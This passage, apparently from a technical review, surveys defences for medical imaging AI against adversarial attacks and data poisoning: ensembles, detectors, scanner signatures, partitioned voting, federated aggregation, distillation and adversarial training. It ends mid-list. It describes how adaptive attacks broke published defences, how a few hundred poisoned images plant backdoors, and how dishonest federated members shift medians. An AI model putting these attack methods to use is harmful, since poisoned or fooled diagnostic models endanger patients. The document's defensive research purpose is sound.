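If the same scans fool all three models, the majority vote is wrong on 30% of scans, which is no better than a single model. An attacker can do more damage by fooling only two models on each scan it targets, since two wrong votes make a majority. If the pair varies from scan to scan, the majority can be wrong on 45% of scans while each model is wrong on only 30%.

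Voting lowers accuracy when an attack fools most of the models most of the time. Under the fast gradient sign method, Paul's three networks classified only 39% to 46% of scans correctly. If their failures had been independent at those rates, a majority vote would have been right on 37.8% of scans, which is below the worst single network. Voting alone therefore does not explain the 82%. Either adversarial training accounts for most of the improvement, or the team made each attacked image for one network and it did not fool the others.

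Averaging probabilities also differs from counting votes because a confident network has more influence on an average. If two networks each give a malignant nodule a 60% chance of being malignant, and an attacker gets the third to give 2%, the vote is still two to one for malignant. But the average is 41%, so an ensemble that averages classifies the nodule as benign. Adversarial examples tend to produce confident mistakes like this, as they did in Finlayson's experiment.

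### An attack designed for the ensemble

Levy, Amit and colleagues (2022), in *The Security of Deep Learning Defences for Medical Imaging*, rebuilt five published defences, including this ensemble, and tried to beat each one with an adaptive attack. They first ran the attacks the designers had used, to check that the rebuilt defences performed about as well as the published ones. They then ran their own attacks within the same perturbation budgets.

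The rebuilt ensemble correctly classified 84.7% of unaltered CT slices, 80.4% under the original attack, and none under the adaptive attack. A single-step attack was enough to reduce its accuracy to zero, even though its members had also been adversarially trained.

Averaging failed because networks with averaged outputs amount to one larger network, whose gradient an attacker can follow. Levy and colleagues did not need to attack the ensemble as a whole, because combining the changes they had worked out separately for each network fooled all of them. Networks that learn the same task from the same scans pick up many of the same patterns, so a change that misleads one is likely to mislead the rest.

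The made-up risk score from earlier shows roughly how much disagreement between members could help. That model multiplied each of 10,000 pixels by +0.01 or −0.01 and gave a healthy patient a score of −1, so the attacker had to change each pixel by 0.01 to reach the cutoff at zero. Two other models might also give this patient −1 but have plus and minus signs unrelated to the first model's or to each other's. When the three models are averaged, the weight keeps its full size of 0.01 at the quarter of pixels where all three signs agree and shrinks to 0.0033 at the rest, where one sign disagrees. The average size is 0.005, so the attacker has to change each pixel by 0.02.

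With 25 unrelated models, the attacker would have to change each pixel by about 0.06. In this example, the necessary change grows roughly with the square root of the number of models, so a hospital would need about four times as many models to double it. Real networks would give less protection because they all have to respond to the same signs of disease, which makes their weights related.

Levy and colleagues rebuilt the ensemble with a different network and different data. The original network performed poorly on their data, so they used ResNet-20, a popular network of similar size. They describe the original CT slices as private, and took theirs from LUNA16, a public collection of lung scans with radiologists' annotations. The 0% figure therefore applies to the rebuilt version. But that version did about as well as the original against the original attack, and the weakness comes from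 averaging similar networks, which both versions do.

The other four defences did not use voting. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Defence | How it works | Task | Untouched | Original attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MGM | Flags scans that cause unusual activity late in the network | Chest X-ray, 14 conditions | 95.2 | 90.4 | 4.0 |
| Denoiser | Removes noise inside the network | Chest X-ray, pneumonia | 85.5 | 43.2 | 3.0 |
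| RBF | Adds layers meant to dampen small changes | Chest X-ray, any condition | 84.6 | 50.0 | 22.9 |
| GMM | Adversarial training plus a separate activity check for each diagnosis | Chest X-ray, pneumonia | 79.5 | 45.4 | 19.4 |
| GMM | Same | Retinal scan, four classes | 99.0 | 52.1 | 14.1 |

The MGM detector's AUROC fell from 0.97 under the original attack to 0, so every attacked X-ray scored as more normal than every untouched one. The RBF layers also failed on models that outline structures. Under the adaptive attack, the Dice score fell from 0.83 to 0.19 for abnormal areas in brain scans and from 0.78 to 0.22 for skin lesions.

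RBF and GMM held up slightly better than the others, which Levy and colleagues attribute to gradients that are harder to compute. That may reflect gradient masking more than real robustness, and a better attack could lower these figures. The RBF result also needs some caution because Levy and colleagues could not get the original code, received no reply from the designers, and used a different network.

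Most of these attacks assumed white-box access. Levy and colleagues argue that this is realistic in medicine, because an attacker can often buy the product that contains the model and extract the model from it. The denoiser's designers had only claimed to protect against attackers who did not know the parameters, so Levy and colleagues also attacked it without using the parameters. They trained an ensemble of networks with the same design, made adversarial examples that fooled the ensemble, and used the most effective ones on the real target. The target's accuracy fell to 3%. This attacker still knew the design of the defence, but the result shows that keeping the parameters secret may not help much.

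### Training the members to disagree

Different random starting values evidently did not make the networks varied enough. Several research groups have tried to build disagreement into the training, commonly by reducing gradient alignment, which is how much a change that misleads one member also misleads another. A standard measure is the cosine of the angle between two members' gradients, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Developers can penalize high alignment in the training objective, so that the networks learn to be accurate with less aligned gradients.

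In *E-SMAD*, Naseem, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared three existing methods of this kind with their own new method. GAL penalises gradient alignment directly. GPMR does too, and it evens out the size of the gradients so that more members contribute to the defence. ADP encourages the members to form different decision boundaries.

E-SMAD uses distillation, in which "student" networks learn from the probabilities that a "teacher" network gives, as well as from the correct labels. Its three students have the same architecture, and they differ because each receives a different version of the teacher's answers. The method works as follows:

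1. Train the teacher on the labelled images.
2. For each student, divide the teacher's raw score for each class by a number called a temperature. A high temperature pulls the score towards zero and so makes the teacher seem less sure about that class.
3. Always give the correct class the lowest temperature, and shuffle the remaining temperatures among the wrong classes differently for each student.
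4. Train each student separately, then average the students' raw scores to classify a new image.

The students should therefore agree on the right answer but differ in how plausible they rate each wrong answer. Naseem and colleagues tested all four methods on small non-medical images: handwritten digits, items of clothing, and colour photographs of ten kinds of object, such as animals and vehicles. The table gives clean accuracy and the attack success rate, which here means the share of correctly classified images that the attack made the ensemble misclassify. Carlini–Wagner is a slower attack that searches for the smallest change that causes an error.

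| Method | Clothing, clean accuracy | Clothing, projected gradient descent | Photographs, clean accuracy | Photographs, projected gradient descent | Photographs, Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | 94.6% | 100% | 92.5% | 100% | 100% |
| GPMR | 90.6% | 54.2% | 78.9% | 100% | 100% |
| GAL | 92.2% | 72.9% | 91.0% | 100% | 96.6% |
| E-SMAD | 94.7% | 78.9% | 91.8% | 88.7% | 100% |

On colour photographs, the closest of the three to medical images in complexity, every method failed almost every time against at least one attack. Projected gradient descent could change each pixel by up to 0.1, compared with 0.02 in Finlayson's experiment, so the ensembles might do better against smaller changes. All four methods did better on handwritten digits, where projected gradient descent succeeded against E-SMAD only 1.9% of the time.

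Most of E-SMAD's benefit came from distillation. The fast gradient sign method fooled the teacher on 90.8% of the photographs and the average student on 36.4%. Combining the students into an ensemble lowered this only to 34.9%. Projected gradient descent fooled the ensemble slightly more often than the average student, on 88.7% of the photographs compared with 87.8%.

Another pair of results suggests gradient masking. Naseem and colleagues also attacked E-SMAD with the basic iterative method, using the same budget, step size and number of steps as for projected gradient descent. In its usual form, this method differs only in starting from the original image instead of a randomly shifted copy. It fooled E-SMAD on 40.5% of the photographs, less than half as many as projected gradient descent did. If a small random shift at the start makes an attack so much more effective, the gradient at the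 original image is probably a poor guide to the model's weaknesses.

Naseem and colleagues call their attacks white-box but do not say whether they targeted the averaged ensemble or individual students. If they attacked students one at a time, an attack on the average could succeed more often than the table shows.

E-SMAD would also lose its main source of variety on lung nodules. With ten classes, the developer can shuffle the temperatures of nine wrong answers. Lung nodules have only two classes, malignant and benign, which leaves one wrong answer and nothing to shuffle. The teacher would therefore give all three students identical training targets, and the students would differ only through chance details of training, much like the networks in Paul's ensemble.

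Combining different kinds of model is another way to get different errors. *Leveraging Statistical Invariants to Fortify CNN-Based Medical Diagnostics Against Adversarial Perturbations* (Chahid, Chahid and colleagues, 2026) pairs a convolutional network with a random forest, a collection of 200 decision trees. The forest receives only summary statistics of the image, such as how lopsided its brightness distribution is and how much fine-grained noise it contains. A decision tree has no useful gradient for an attacker to follow, because its output changes only when a statistic crosses a threshold.

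This ensemble flags altered X-rays and does not diagnose patients. Against the stronger of two attacks, its AUROC was 0.919, compared with 0.901 for the network alone. It also raised 108 false alarms, compared with the network's 138. These gains are modest. Chahid and colleagues acknowledge that they mainly tested attacks designed without considering the random forest. They expect that attacking the whole ensemble is possible but takes more computing power. An attacker could look for changes that fool the network while keeping the statistics within their normal range.

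### A detector trained against adaptive attacks

Yao, He and Zhou (2021), in *Medical Aegis*, describe a defence designed to handle adaptive attackers, which attaches a detector to a single diagnostic network. They first measured how far an attacker could push the activity in different layers of a network that reads retinal photographs. Changes of up to 4/256 per pixel could raise the average activity by 481% in the next-to-last layer but by only 7% in the first. Fairly strong JPEG compression reduced the rise in the next-to-last layer to 54% and removed the rise in the first.

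Many detectors examine the late layers because attacks disturb these most. But an attacker who can change the late layers so freely can also make them look normal, which is harder to do with the early layers. Medical Aegis therefore compresses each image before the network processes it, then checks the activity in both early and late layers with a detector specific to the predicted diagnosis. The detector's training includes adversarial examples aimed at the detector itself, with a maximum change per pixel that grows in stages from 1/256 to 16/256.

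Yao and colleagues tested the system on retinal photographs and chest X-rays, using attacks designed with full knowledge of its parameters and adapted to the compression. The AUROC for telling attacked images from untouched ones was between 0.987 and 1 with compression and between 0.90 and 0.93 without it. Detection depended heavily on the early layers. In one comparison, a detector using only an early layer scored 0.999 against the full-knowledge attack, while one using only a late layer scored 0.42, which is worse than guessing.

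The system performed worse against an older attack, a version of Carlini–Wagner that limits the overall size of the change to an image instead of the change to each pixel. On retinal photographs the AUROC was 0.92 to 0.94, lower than the 0.97 to 0.98 the detector achieved without compression. Yao and colleagues suspect that the detector had overfitted to the attacks used to train it. If so, a kind of attack not included in its training could do more damage.

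An outside test of Medical Aegis is important, but none appears to have been published. Its designers chose and tuned the attacks themselves, and they used projected gradient descent both to generate the training attacks and to drive the strongest test attacks. Levy, Amit and colleagues broke five other defences but did not test Medical Aegis. The published version of their study, *The Security of Deep Learning Defenses in Medical Imaging* (2024), states that no earlier study considered an informed attacker, which overlooks Medical Aegis. Medical Aegis has better evidence behind it than those five defences, but it has not been tested in the same way.

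### Signing images at the scanner

Levy and colleagues concluded that hospitals should concentrate on stopping attackers from altering images. They recommend securing the image archive and having scanners sign every image digitally. Team member Yisroel Mirsky also argues for conventional security over algorithmic defences in a discussion paper (Mirsky, in *The Integrity of Medical AI*).

Securing the archive mostly requires ordinary computer security. Eichelberg, Kleber and Kämmerer (2020), in *Cybersecurity in PACS and Medical Imaging*, recommend keeping medical devices on a separate part of the network, installing updates promptly, allowing only approved programs to run, and giving staff only the access their work requires. These measures offer less protection against a doctor or technician who has a legitimate reason to open the images. A digital signature can expose a change no matter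 who makes it, unless that person can get the scanner to sign the altered version.

Signing works in three steps:

1. The scanner computes a hash of the finished image file.
2. It encrypts the hash with a private key that only the scanner holds. The result is the signature, which travels with the file.
3. Before a radiologist or model reads the image, the software decrypts the signature with a matching public key and compares the result with a fresh hash of the file. If the two differ, somebody has changed the file.

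Finlayson and colleagues had already proposed storing a hash at capture. An intruder could replace a plain hash kept next to the image, but cannot forge a signature without the private key. Unlike a detector, a signature check catches any change to the image, even to a single pixel, however the attacker chose it.

A signature proves only that the file has not changed since the scanner signed it. It would not reveal a sticker on the patient's skin, or malicious software that alters the image inside the scanner before signing. Someone who steals the private key can sign anything. Photographs that patients take at home for telemedicine have no scanner signature. Hospitals also have years of unsigned scans, and if their software accepts those, an attacker can delete the signature from an altered image. Signing images does not protect the model file or the labels in a training set, although it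 would expose tampering with stored images that a developer later uses for training.

Routine processing can also break a signature, for example when an archive compresses an image or someone corrects signed patient details. DICOM, the international standard for medical images, addresses this in its *Security and System Management Profiles* (2026), which sets out a basic profile for products that create and check signatures. The profile is optional, but products that claim to follow it must check signatures "wherever possible". A stricter profile for archives requires them to pass on the contents of each image bit for bit as they arrived.

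Nobody appears to have published a count of the hospitals that sign their images. The DICOM standard gained support for signatures in 2001, but in 2022 Levy and colleagues reported only that some scanners could create them. In an undated blog post, *Why Secure DICOM is Poorly Accepted*, the security company MedCrypt calls manufacturers' support for DICOM's security features and hospitals' use of them "surprisingly limited". MedCrypt has an interest in this conclusion, and the post is about security features in general, not just signatures.

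There is better evidence on how well hospitals secure their archives. Levy and colleagues expect ordinary security to work so well because they regard hospital imaging networks as closed systems. But in *A Hidden Vulnerability in Healthcare*, Huq and Alves found 3,627 medical imaging servers in more than 100 countries that anyone could reach from the internet in November and December 2025. Nearly all of them accepted connections without checking the name of the system they were supposed to be communicating with, and 321 ran a 2009 version of an image viewer.

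These servers are not a fair sample of hospitals, because an organisation that leaves its archive open to the internet probably neglects other protections too. The survey, by a security company, found that only five of the 3,627 servers used the port reserved for encrypted connections, which DICOM has supported since 1999. It did not look at signatures.

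## Training separate models on separate parts of the data

A scanner's signature does not stop an insider who adds poisoned images during routine data contributions. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi et al., 2026) describes such a case. A hospital network trains a radiology model on a million images, and an insider adds about 250 poisoned ones. The model starts to miss early lung cancers, mostly in certain demographic groups. The errors look like familiar health inequalities, so nobody finds the cause until a retrospective study years later.

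The case is hypothetical, and in Karolinska Institutet's *AI’s promise in health care comes with a hidden vulnerability* (2026), an interview about the article, Abtahi says he is not suggesting that such attacks are happening in health care. The case is still a useful test for a defence that trains many models on separate parts of the data, so that each poisoned image is used to train only one of them.

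### How far 250 images go

Abtahi and colleagues reviewed 41 security studies from 2019 to 2025 and concluded that 100 to 500 poisoned examples can compromise a model, typically with an attack success rate of at least 60%. For convolutional networks, they give success rates of 70% to 95%. They also conclude that success depends on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data. They attribute this to repeated passes through the data during training. Over three to five passes, a model processes 250 poisoned images 750 to 1,250 times in total, however many clean images the data contains.

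This is weaker evidence about hospitals than it sounds. The image experiments were laboratory benchmarks that mostly used everyday photographs, with some medical datasets. The argument about repetition also works best for an artificial trigger, because no clean image contains the trigger, so none can correct what the model learns from the poisoned images. In the lung cancer case, the trigger is the patient's demographic group. If the million images include 1,000 correctly labelled early cancers from that group, the 250 mislabelled ones are only a fifth of the group's early cancers, and the model would probably learn more from the correctly labelled ones.

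Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested a backdoor attack on a dataset of 1.28 million photographs of 1,000 kinds of object. They pasted a black square into the middle of some training images and changed their labels. With a square 16 pixels wide on images 64 pixels wide, 32 poisoned images gave an attack success rate of 70%, and 128 gave 95%. With a single-pixel trigger, 384 poisoned images gave a success rate of only 0.5%, and 1,281 gave 67%. A few hundred poisoned images in a million can therefore be enough, but the number needed depends heavily on how conspicuous the trigger is.

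### Watching for disagreement

Abtahi and colleagues propose detecting poisoned models by comparing them with others. Their framework, MEDLEY, runs several different models on each case and keeps dissenting answers instead of merging all the answers into one. For the radiology model, the comparison would include its two previous versions and models from other vendors. The hospital first measures how often the models disagree in normal use, then looks for changes, such as a rise in disagreement about one group of patients. Staff investigate whether the cause is poisoning, a hard set of cases or an improvement in the newest model.

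Disagreements need to be counted by group because a backdoor that affects one group may barely change the total. Suppose a hospital reads 100,000 scans a year and its models normally disagree on 4% of them, or 4,000. If a backdoor causes 50 more disagreements, the total rises to 4,050, which is within the usual variation of about 60 either way. But if all 50 are in a group with 2,000 scans a year, disagreements in that group rise from about 80 to 130, well outside the usual variation of about 9.

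Comparison with older versions fails if the insider has been adding images for years, since the older versions would have learned the same backdoor. Models from different vendors could also share a backdoor if they were all trained on the same public dataset. Abtahi and colleagues state that nobody has validated their proposed set-ups or assessed their cost, and they do not know how many false alarms clinicians would face.

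### From bagging to separate parts

Bagging, short for bootstrap aggregating, is an older way to train several models from one dataset. The developer trains each model on a random sample of the data, usually as large as the dataset itself and with repeats allowed, then combines the models' predictions by vote. Biggio and colleagues proposed it as a defence against poisoning in 2011. Each example is missing from about 37% of the samples, so a single odd record cannot distort every model.

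Bagging does very little against 250 poisoned images in a million if each sample is as large as the full dataset. Each sample then contains 250 poisoned copies on average, about as many as a single model would be trained on. Smaller samples help. If each model is trained on only 2,000 images drawn from the million, about 61% of the models get no poisoned images. Jia and colleagues later derived a guarantee for bagging, but it holds only with a certain probability because the samples are random.

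Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, removed the randomness. Their method works as follows:

1. Compute a number from each training example, such as the sum of an image's pixel values. Divide it by k, the number of parts, and use the remainder to assign the example to a part.
2. Train one model on each part. Sort the examples first and fix the random seed, so that the same part always produces the same model.
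3. Let the k models vote on each new image. If two answers tie, choose the one that comes first in a fixed order.

The developer assigns each example to a part based only on the example itself. If the developer assigned images in the order they arrived, one extra image could shift all the later ones into different parts and change every model.

An inserted image lands in one part, so it can change at most one model's vote. In the worst case, that vote moves from the winning answer to the runner-up, which shrinks the lead by two. If the winning answer leads by g votes and also wins ties, it is therefore guaranteed to keep winning after up to g/2 insertions, rounded down. If the runner-up wins ties, the limit is (g − 1)/2, rounded down. Deleting an image has the same effect as inserting one. Altering an image counts as a deletion plus an insertion, because the altered version may land in a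 different part.

A hospital can apply this method to data that may already contain poison. If 100 models vote 70 to 30 on a scan, a lead of 40, and the attacker inserted at most 19 images, removing those images would not change the answer. The guarantee also covers backdoors, as long as the trigger would not fool models trained on clean data. The answer may still be wrong, since the models could make the same mistake without the poison.

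### Accuracy and guarantees in tests

Levine and Feizi tested the method on small non-medical images. The last column gives the number of insertions or deletions at which the method still guaranteed the right answer for half the test images.

| Task | Training images | Parts | Average accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 60,000 | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
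| Handwritten digits | 60,000 | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| Traffic signs | 39,209 | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 39,209 | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |
| Colour photographs | 50,000 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| Colour photographs | 50,000 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| Colour photographs | 50,000 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None |

Splitting the data into more parts allows the winning class a larger lead, up to k votes for k parts, but each model then learns from fewer images and makes more mistakes, which narrows the lead. Digits are so easy to classify that 50 images per model are enough. On photographs, going from 50 parts to 250 lowered both the accuracy and the guarantee. Medical images are likely to behave more like the photographs.

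Results are far better if the attacker can change only labels. Levine and Feizi's second method first trains every model on all the images without labels, then gives each model the labels from its own part. With 1,000 parts, accuracy on the photographs was 89.0%, and half of them were still classified correctly with 392 labels changed. A hospital with a fixed list of signed images would be close to this situation, because an intruder on the annotation server could alter labels but not images. The method would not help against an insider who adds new images.

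Later papers tried to improve this voting method. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) trains models on overlapping parts of the data, assigning each example to several models in a fixed pattern that limits how many votes it can affect. *Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) adds a second round in which every model chooses between the two leading answers. Models that first voted for another answer now help decide between these two, which usually widens the lead.

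With photographs split into 50 parts and up to 20 images poisoned, Rezaei and colleagues raised the share of test images with a guaranteed correct answer from 19.9% to 47.6%. The second round of voting added at most 3.7 percentage points on photographs. The rest came from improving each part's vote by averaging 32 networks trained on that part. With 16 networks per part, the share was only 27.5%, but going from 16 to 32 made almost no difference on traffic signs, so the jump may have another cause as well. A second round is useless when the only possible answers are "cancer" and "no cancer", because every model has already chosen between those two in the first round.

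The newest result suggests that a vote may not need so many parts. Levine and Feizi assume that one poisoned example is enough to flip a model's vote, although it often takes many. Under their counting rule, ten parts could never withstand more than five changed labels. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) calculate how many changed labels each model can withstand and add this to the count. On photographs, ten parts then withstood a median of 219 changed labels, compared with 173 for 1,000 parts.

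Both figures are for the same type of network. Levine and Feizi's networks had already reached 392 with 1,000 parts, so ten parts may not be the best choice overall. The calculation also covers only changed labels, and the main results are exact only for infinitely wide networks. A hospital therefore cannot yet use it to predict how 250 added scans would affect ten ordinary networks.

### 500 models and a rare disease

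To guarantee that 250 insertions can't change the radiology model's answer in Abtahi's scenario, the correct answer has to lead by about 500 votes. That takes at least 500 models, each trained on at most 2,000 of the million images, and with only 500 models, all of them have to agree. If 80% of the models usually get a scan right, the lead is 60% of the votes, so 834 models are needed, with about 1,200 images each. If 60% get it right, 2,500 models are needed, with 400 images each.

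After such a split, each model might still have enough examples to learn common findings, but it would not have enough to learn rare ones. The table illustrates this for diseases of different frequency, using a made-up dataset of a million images split at random into 500 parts.

| Share of images that show the disease | Images in total | Average per model | Models that never see it |
|---|---|---|---|
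| 1 in 10 | 100,000 | 200 | 0 |
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 20 | 0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 2 | About 68 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 0.2 | About 409 |

A model trained without any examples of a disease cannot predict it. For the rarest disease in the table, at most 100 of the 500 models could give the right diagnosis, so the others would always outvote them. A wrong diagnosis would then win by a large margin, and the guarantee would hold for that diagnosis.

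In Wang and Feizi's tests on photographs, accuracy fell quickly even when they split the data into only a few parts. A single network trained on all 1.28 million images was right 52.5% of the time. Splitting the images into three parts reduced this to 35.9%, and splitting them into 16 reduced it to 18.3%. Telling 1,000 kinds of object apart is much harder than making a yes-or-no diagnosis, so a pneumonia model should lose less accuracy. When Wang and Feizi counted an answer as right if the true class was among the top 100, accuracy fell less, from 97.0% to 83.2%.

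Training all 16 networks took 2.9 hours, compared with 5.3 hours for the single network, because the team used narrower networks for the smaller parts of the data. Classifying 50,000 images took at most two minutes.

In practice, voting can withstand more poisoned images than its guarantee covers, because one poisoned image seldom changes a model's vote. With 16 models, each trained on a separate part of the data, the guarantee covers at most eight inserted images. With 32 poisoned images and the large square trigger, the attack succeeded 22.5% of the time against the 16 models and 70.3% against the single network. With 384 poisoned images, the rates were 97.3% and 98.3%. The insider's 250 images fall between the amounts tested, but 128 were enough for the attack to succeed 83.5% of the time against the 16 models.

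These figures also qualify the claim that only the number of poisoned images matters. When 384 poisoned images were spread over 16 parts, each model received about 24, and the attack nearly always worked. The attack worked less often on the single network, even though it received 32. That network also had 16 times as many clean images as each of the 16 models, which suggests that dilution gives some protection.

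Wang and Feizi suggest a way to decide how many parts a dataset allows that takes little computation. The developer trains single models on smaller and smaller random samples, finds the smallest sample that still gives acceptable accuracy, and divides the dataset's size by that sample's size. If a pneumonia model needs 50,000 images, a million images allow 20 parts, and inserting nine or ten poisoned images cannot change the result of a unanimous vote by the 20 models.

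*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that no defence can do much better. It conjectures that if even the most efficient learner needs n clean examples to answer correctly, a dataset of N examples can tolerate only about N/n poisoned ones. If a model needs 1,000 cases of a disease that appears in 1% of images, it needs 100,000 images in total, so a dataset of a million images could tolerate only about ten poisoned ones for that disease. For a disease ten times rarer, the limit would be about one.

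### A guarantee without splitting the data

Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, train one model on all the data. At each training step, they calculate the lowest and highest values each parameter could have reached if an attacker had tampered with up to n images in the current batch and each earlier one. After training, they check whether every model within these ranges would give the same answer.

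They tried this on cross-sectional scans of the retina. They assumed an attacker might poison the scans showing drusen (deposits under the retina), the rarest of the dataset's three diseases. They first trained a small network on data without drusen cases to tell normal scans from abnormal ones. They then added drusen cases and retrained only the last layer, in batches of 6,000 scans, half of which showed drusen.

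The guaranteed accuracy fell as the assumed number of false labels rose. At about 600 false labels per batch, a fifth of the drusen scans, it was no higher than the network's accuracy before training on drusen. An attacker who could alter pixels by up to 0.02 had the same effect with about 500 scans per batch. Beyond these points, the hospital could no longer be sure that training on the drusen scans was better than leaving the network as it was.

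Tolerating several hundred bad scans per batch is not comparable to tolerating nine insertions, because the retinal attacker could change only labels, or only pixels within a small limit, and most of the network was already fixed. When Sosnin and colleagues compared the two approaches under the same attack on handwritten digits, their method never outperformed voting. The calculated ranges also widen quickly in deep networks. The guarantee gave little protection against backdoors, because the retinal network was very sensitive to tiny changes in a scan even without poisoning.

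### One vote for each hospital

The data can also be divided by hospital instead of at random. If 40 hospitals each train a model on their own images, an insider at one hospital can corrupt only that hospital's vote, however many images they add. A vote of 22 to 18 would become 21 to 19 at worst, leaving the result unchanged. If a million images were divided equally among the hospitals, each model would have 25,000 to learn from instead of 2,000.

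Suppose the hospitals vote 31 to 9 that a scan shows no cancer. If ten corrupted hospitals switch sides, "no cancer" still wins 21 to 19. If 11 switch, the vote is tied at 20 to 20. The original answer therefore survives 11 corrupted hospitals if "no cancer" wins ties, and ten if "cancer" does.

The hospitals could also refer close votes to a radiologist. To be safe against five corrupted members, they would refer every scan with a lead of fewer than 12 votes. The five could still create extra work for radiologists by shrinking leads, but they could not cause a wrong diagnosis that the other hospitals' models would have avoided.

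The count works only if corruption at one hospital doesn't affect the other hospitals' models. If all 40 models start from the same pretrained network, a backdoor in that network could affect every vote. A company that labels scans for 12 of the hospitals could corrupt 12 votes.

Models from honest hospitals also disagree. Hospitals use different scanners and treat different patients, so a model trained at one may do worse on another's scans. If 34 of the 40 models classify a typical scan correctly, the correct answer leads by 28 votes, and that lead survives 13 or 14 corrupted hospitals. If only 24 do, the lead is 8 and survives three or four. A 31 to 9 vote does not reveal whether the nine models in the minority come from corrupted hospitals, are mistaken or are the only ones that are right. Three cancer centres might hold nearly all the images of a rare tumour, and the models from the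 other 37 hospitals would then outvote the only ones able to recognise it.

### Federated learning with medians and trimmed means

Federated learning avoids that problem because the hospitals train one joint model on all their images, including the cancer centres' images of rare tumours. In each round of training, a server combines the parameter changes that the hospitals send and returns the updated model to them.

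If the server averages the changes, one hospital can ruin the result. Suppose seven honest hospitals want to change a certain parameter by 0.2, 0.4, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2, 1.6 and 1.8, which average 1.0. If a dishonest eighth hospital sends −100, the average falls to −11.6, but the median, or middle value, only falls from 1.0 to 0.9. A trimmed mean, which drops a fixed number of the highest and lowest values before averaging, gives similar protection.

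An informed attacker sends values that each look honest. If three dishonest hospitals join the seven and all send 0.2, the same as one of the honest members, the median falls to 0.6. So does the trimmed mean, if the server drops the three highest and three lowest values. The attackers can repeat this in every round. They succeed because the honest hospitals' values differ so much. If those values had been spread in the same pattern but a tenth as widely, from 0.92 to 1.08, three copies of the lowest would have moved both results only to 0.96.

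The trimming is also unfair when honest hospitals differ. It discards the 1.8, and if the hospital sent that value because it treats a rare disease, the joint model learns less about the disease. Abtahi and colleagues suggest monitoring which hospital's model differs most from the others, but that might well be the model from a specialist centre.

They list robust aggregation (medians, trimmed means and similar rules) as the main defence for federated learning, but also call it inadequate against sophisticated attackers. The only federated result in their summary of experiments comes from a simulated group fine-tuning a language model, in which one malicious member with 250 poisoned examples achieved a success rate of at least 60%. They report no medical trial of medians or trimmed means, so it is unclear how much either would help a real group of hospitals.

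*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) reports one relevant result outside image classification, where a vote among 20 copies of a small language model, each trained on a separate part of the data, cut one attack's success rate from 35.7% to 1.5%.

The choice between joint and separate models may soon matter on a large scale, because the European Health Data Space will connect the health data of 27 countries and about 450 million people. The European Commission has until March 2027 to adopt the detailed rules. Abtahi and colleagues expect the system to use federated learning, and warn that three to five compromised countries could poison a joint model. If each country trained its own model instead and the models voted, a 19-to-8 result would stand even if five countries were compromised. But Malta would have to train its model only on patients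 from its own population of just over half a million.

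## Training a chest X-ray model to have a smoother boundary

Splitting the training data limits the damage from poisoned images, but an attacker can still fool the resulting models with a small change to a scan. A developer can instead train one model so that small changes to a scan change its output only slightly. Researchers have mainly tried two methods, defensive distillation and adversarial training. Defensive distillation turned out to keep the usual attacks from finding a model's weaknesses without removing them. Adversarial training does reduce the weaknesses, but it often lowers accuracy on unaltered scans.

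### Defensive distillation

The last step of a classifier turns raw scores into probabilities with a function called softmax. If z_i is the score for diagnosis i, its probability is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T),

where the sum runs over all the diagnoses and T is the temperature, normally 1. A high temperature pulls the probabilities together. If an X-ray scores 4 for pneumonia and 0 for normal, the probability of pneumonia is 98% at T = 1 but only 51% at T = 100.

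Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, used the temperature as follows:

1. Train a network on the labelled images at a high temperature.
2. Run it on the same images and record its probabilities.
3. Train a second network of the same design at the same temperature, using the recorded probabilities as labels.
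4. Set the temperature back to 1 and use the second network.

An ordinary label marks an X-ray as 100% pneumonia, which pushes the network towards extreme confidence. A recorded probability of 80% shows that the image looks partly normal. (The E-SMAD ensemble also trains on such probabilities, but to make its members differ.) Papernot and colleagues argued that the output of the second network, trained on these probabilities, would change more gradually around each training image. In their tests, the attack success rate fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on handwritten digits and from 87.89% to 5.11% on small colour photographs.

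A year later, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) showed why these figures were so low. A network trained at T = 100 must produce scores 100 times as large to give confident probabilities, so a gap of 4 between the scores for pneumonia and normal becomes a gap of 400. When the temperature returns to 1, the probability of "normal" is about 10⁻¹⁷⁴. Computers usually store these numbers in a 32-bit format, which rounds a value this small to zero. The gradient then becomes zero too, which is gradient masking, as in the earlier example of rounded pixels.

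Dividing the scores by 100 restores the gradient without changing which score is highest, so the decision boundary does not move. Carlini and Wagner designed attacks that use the raw scores instead of the probabilities, and these succeeded on every image. The older attack's success rate had fallen from 91% at T = 1 to 0.5% at T = 100, but the size of the change the new attacks needed was unrelated to the temperature. Adversarial examples made for an ordinary network also fooled the distilled one if the ordinary network misclassified them with high confidence.

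### Attacking the model while it learns

Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that make the average loss L low on the training images. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the objective of adversarial training as

minimise over θ the average of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where x is an image, y is its correct label and S is the set of changes the attacker may make, such as all changes of at most 0.03 per pixel. The inner maximum is an attack on the current model, and the outer minimum is the training. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so developers approximate it with projected gradient descent. One round of training goes like this:

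1. Take a batch of X-rays with their correct labels.
2. Add a small random change to each one, within the limit.
3. Run projected gradient descent from there, typically for seven to ten steps.
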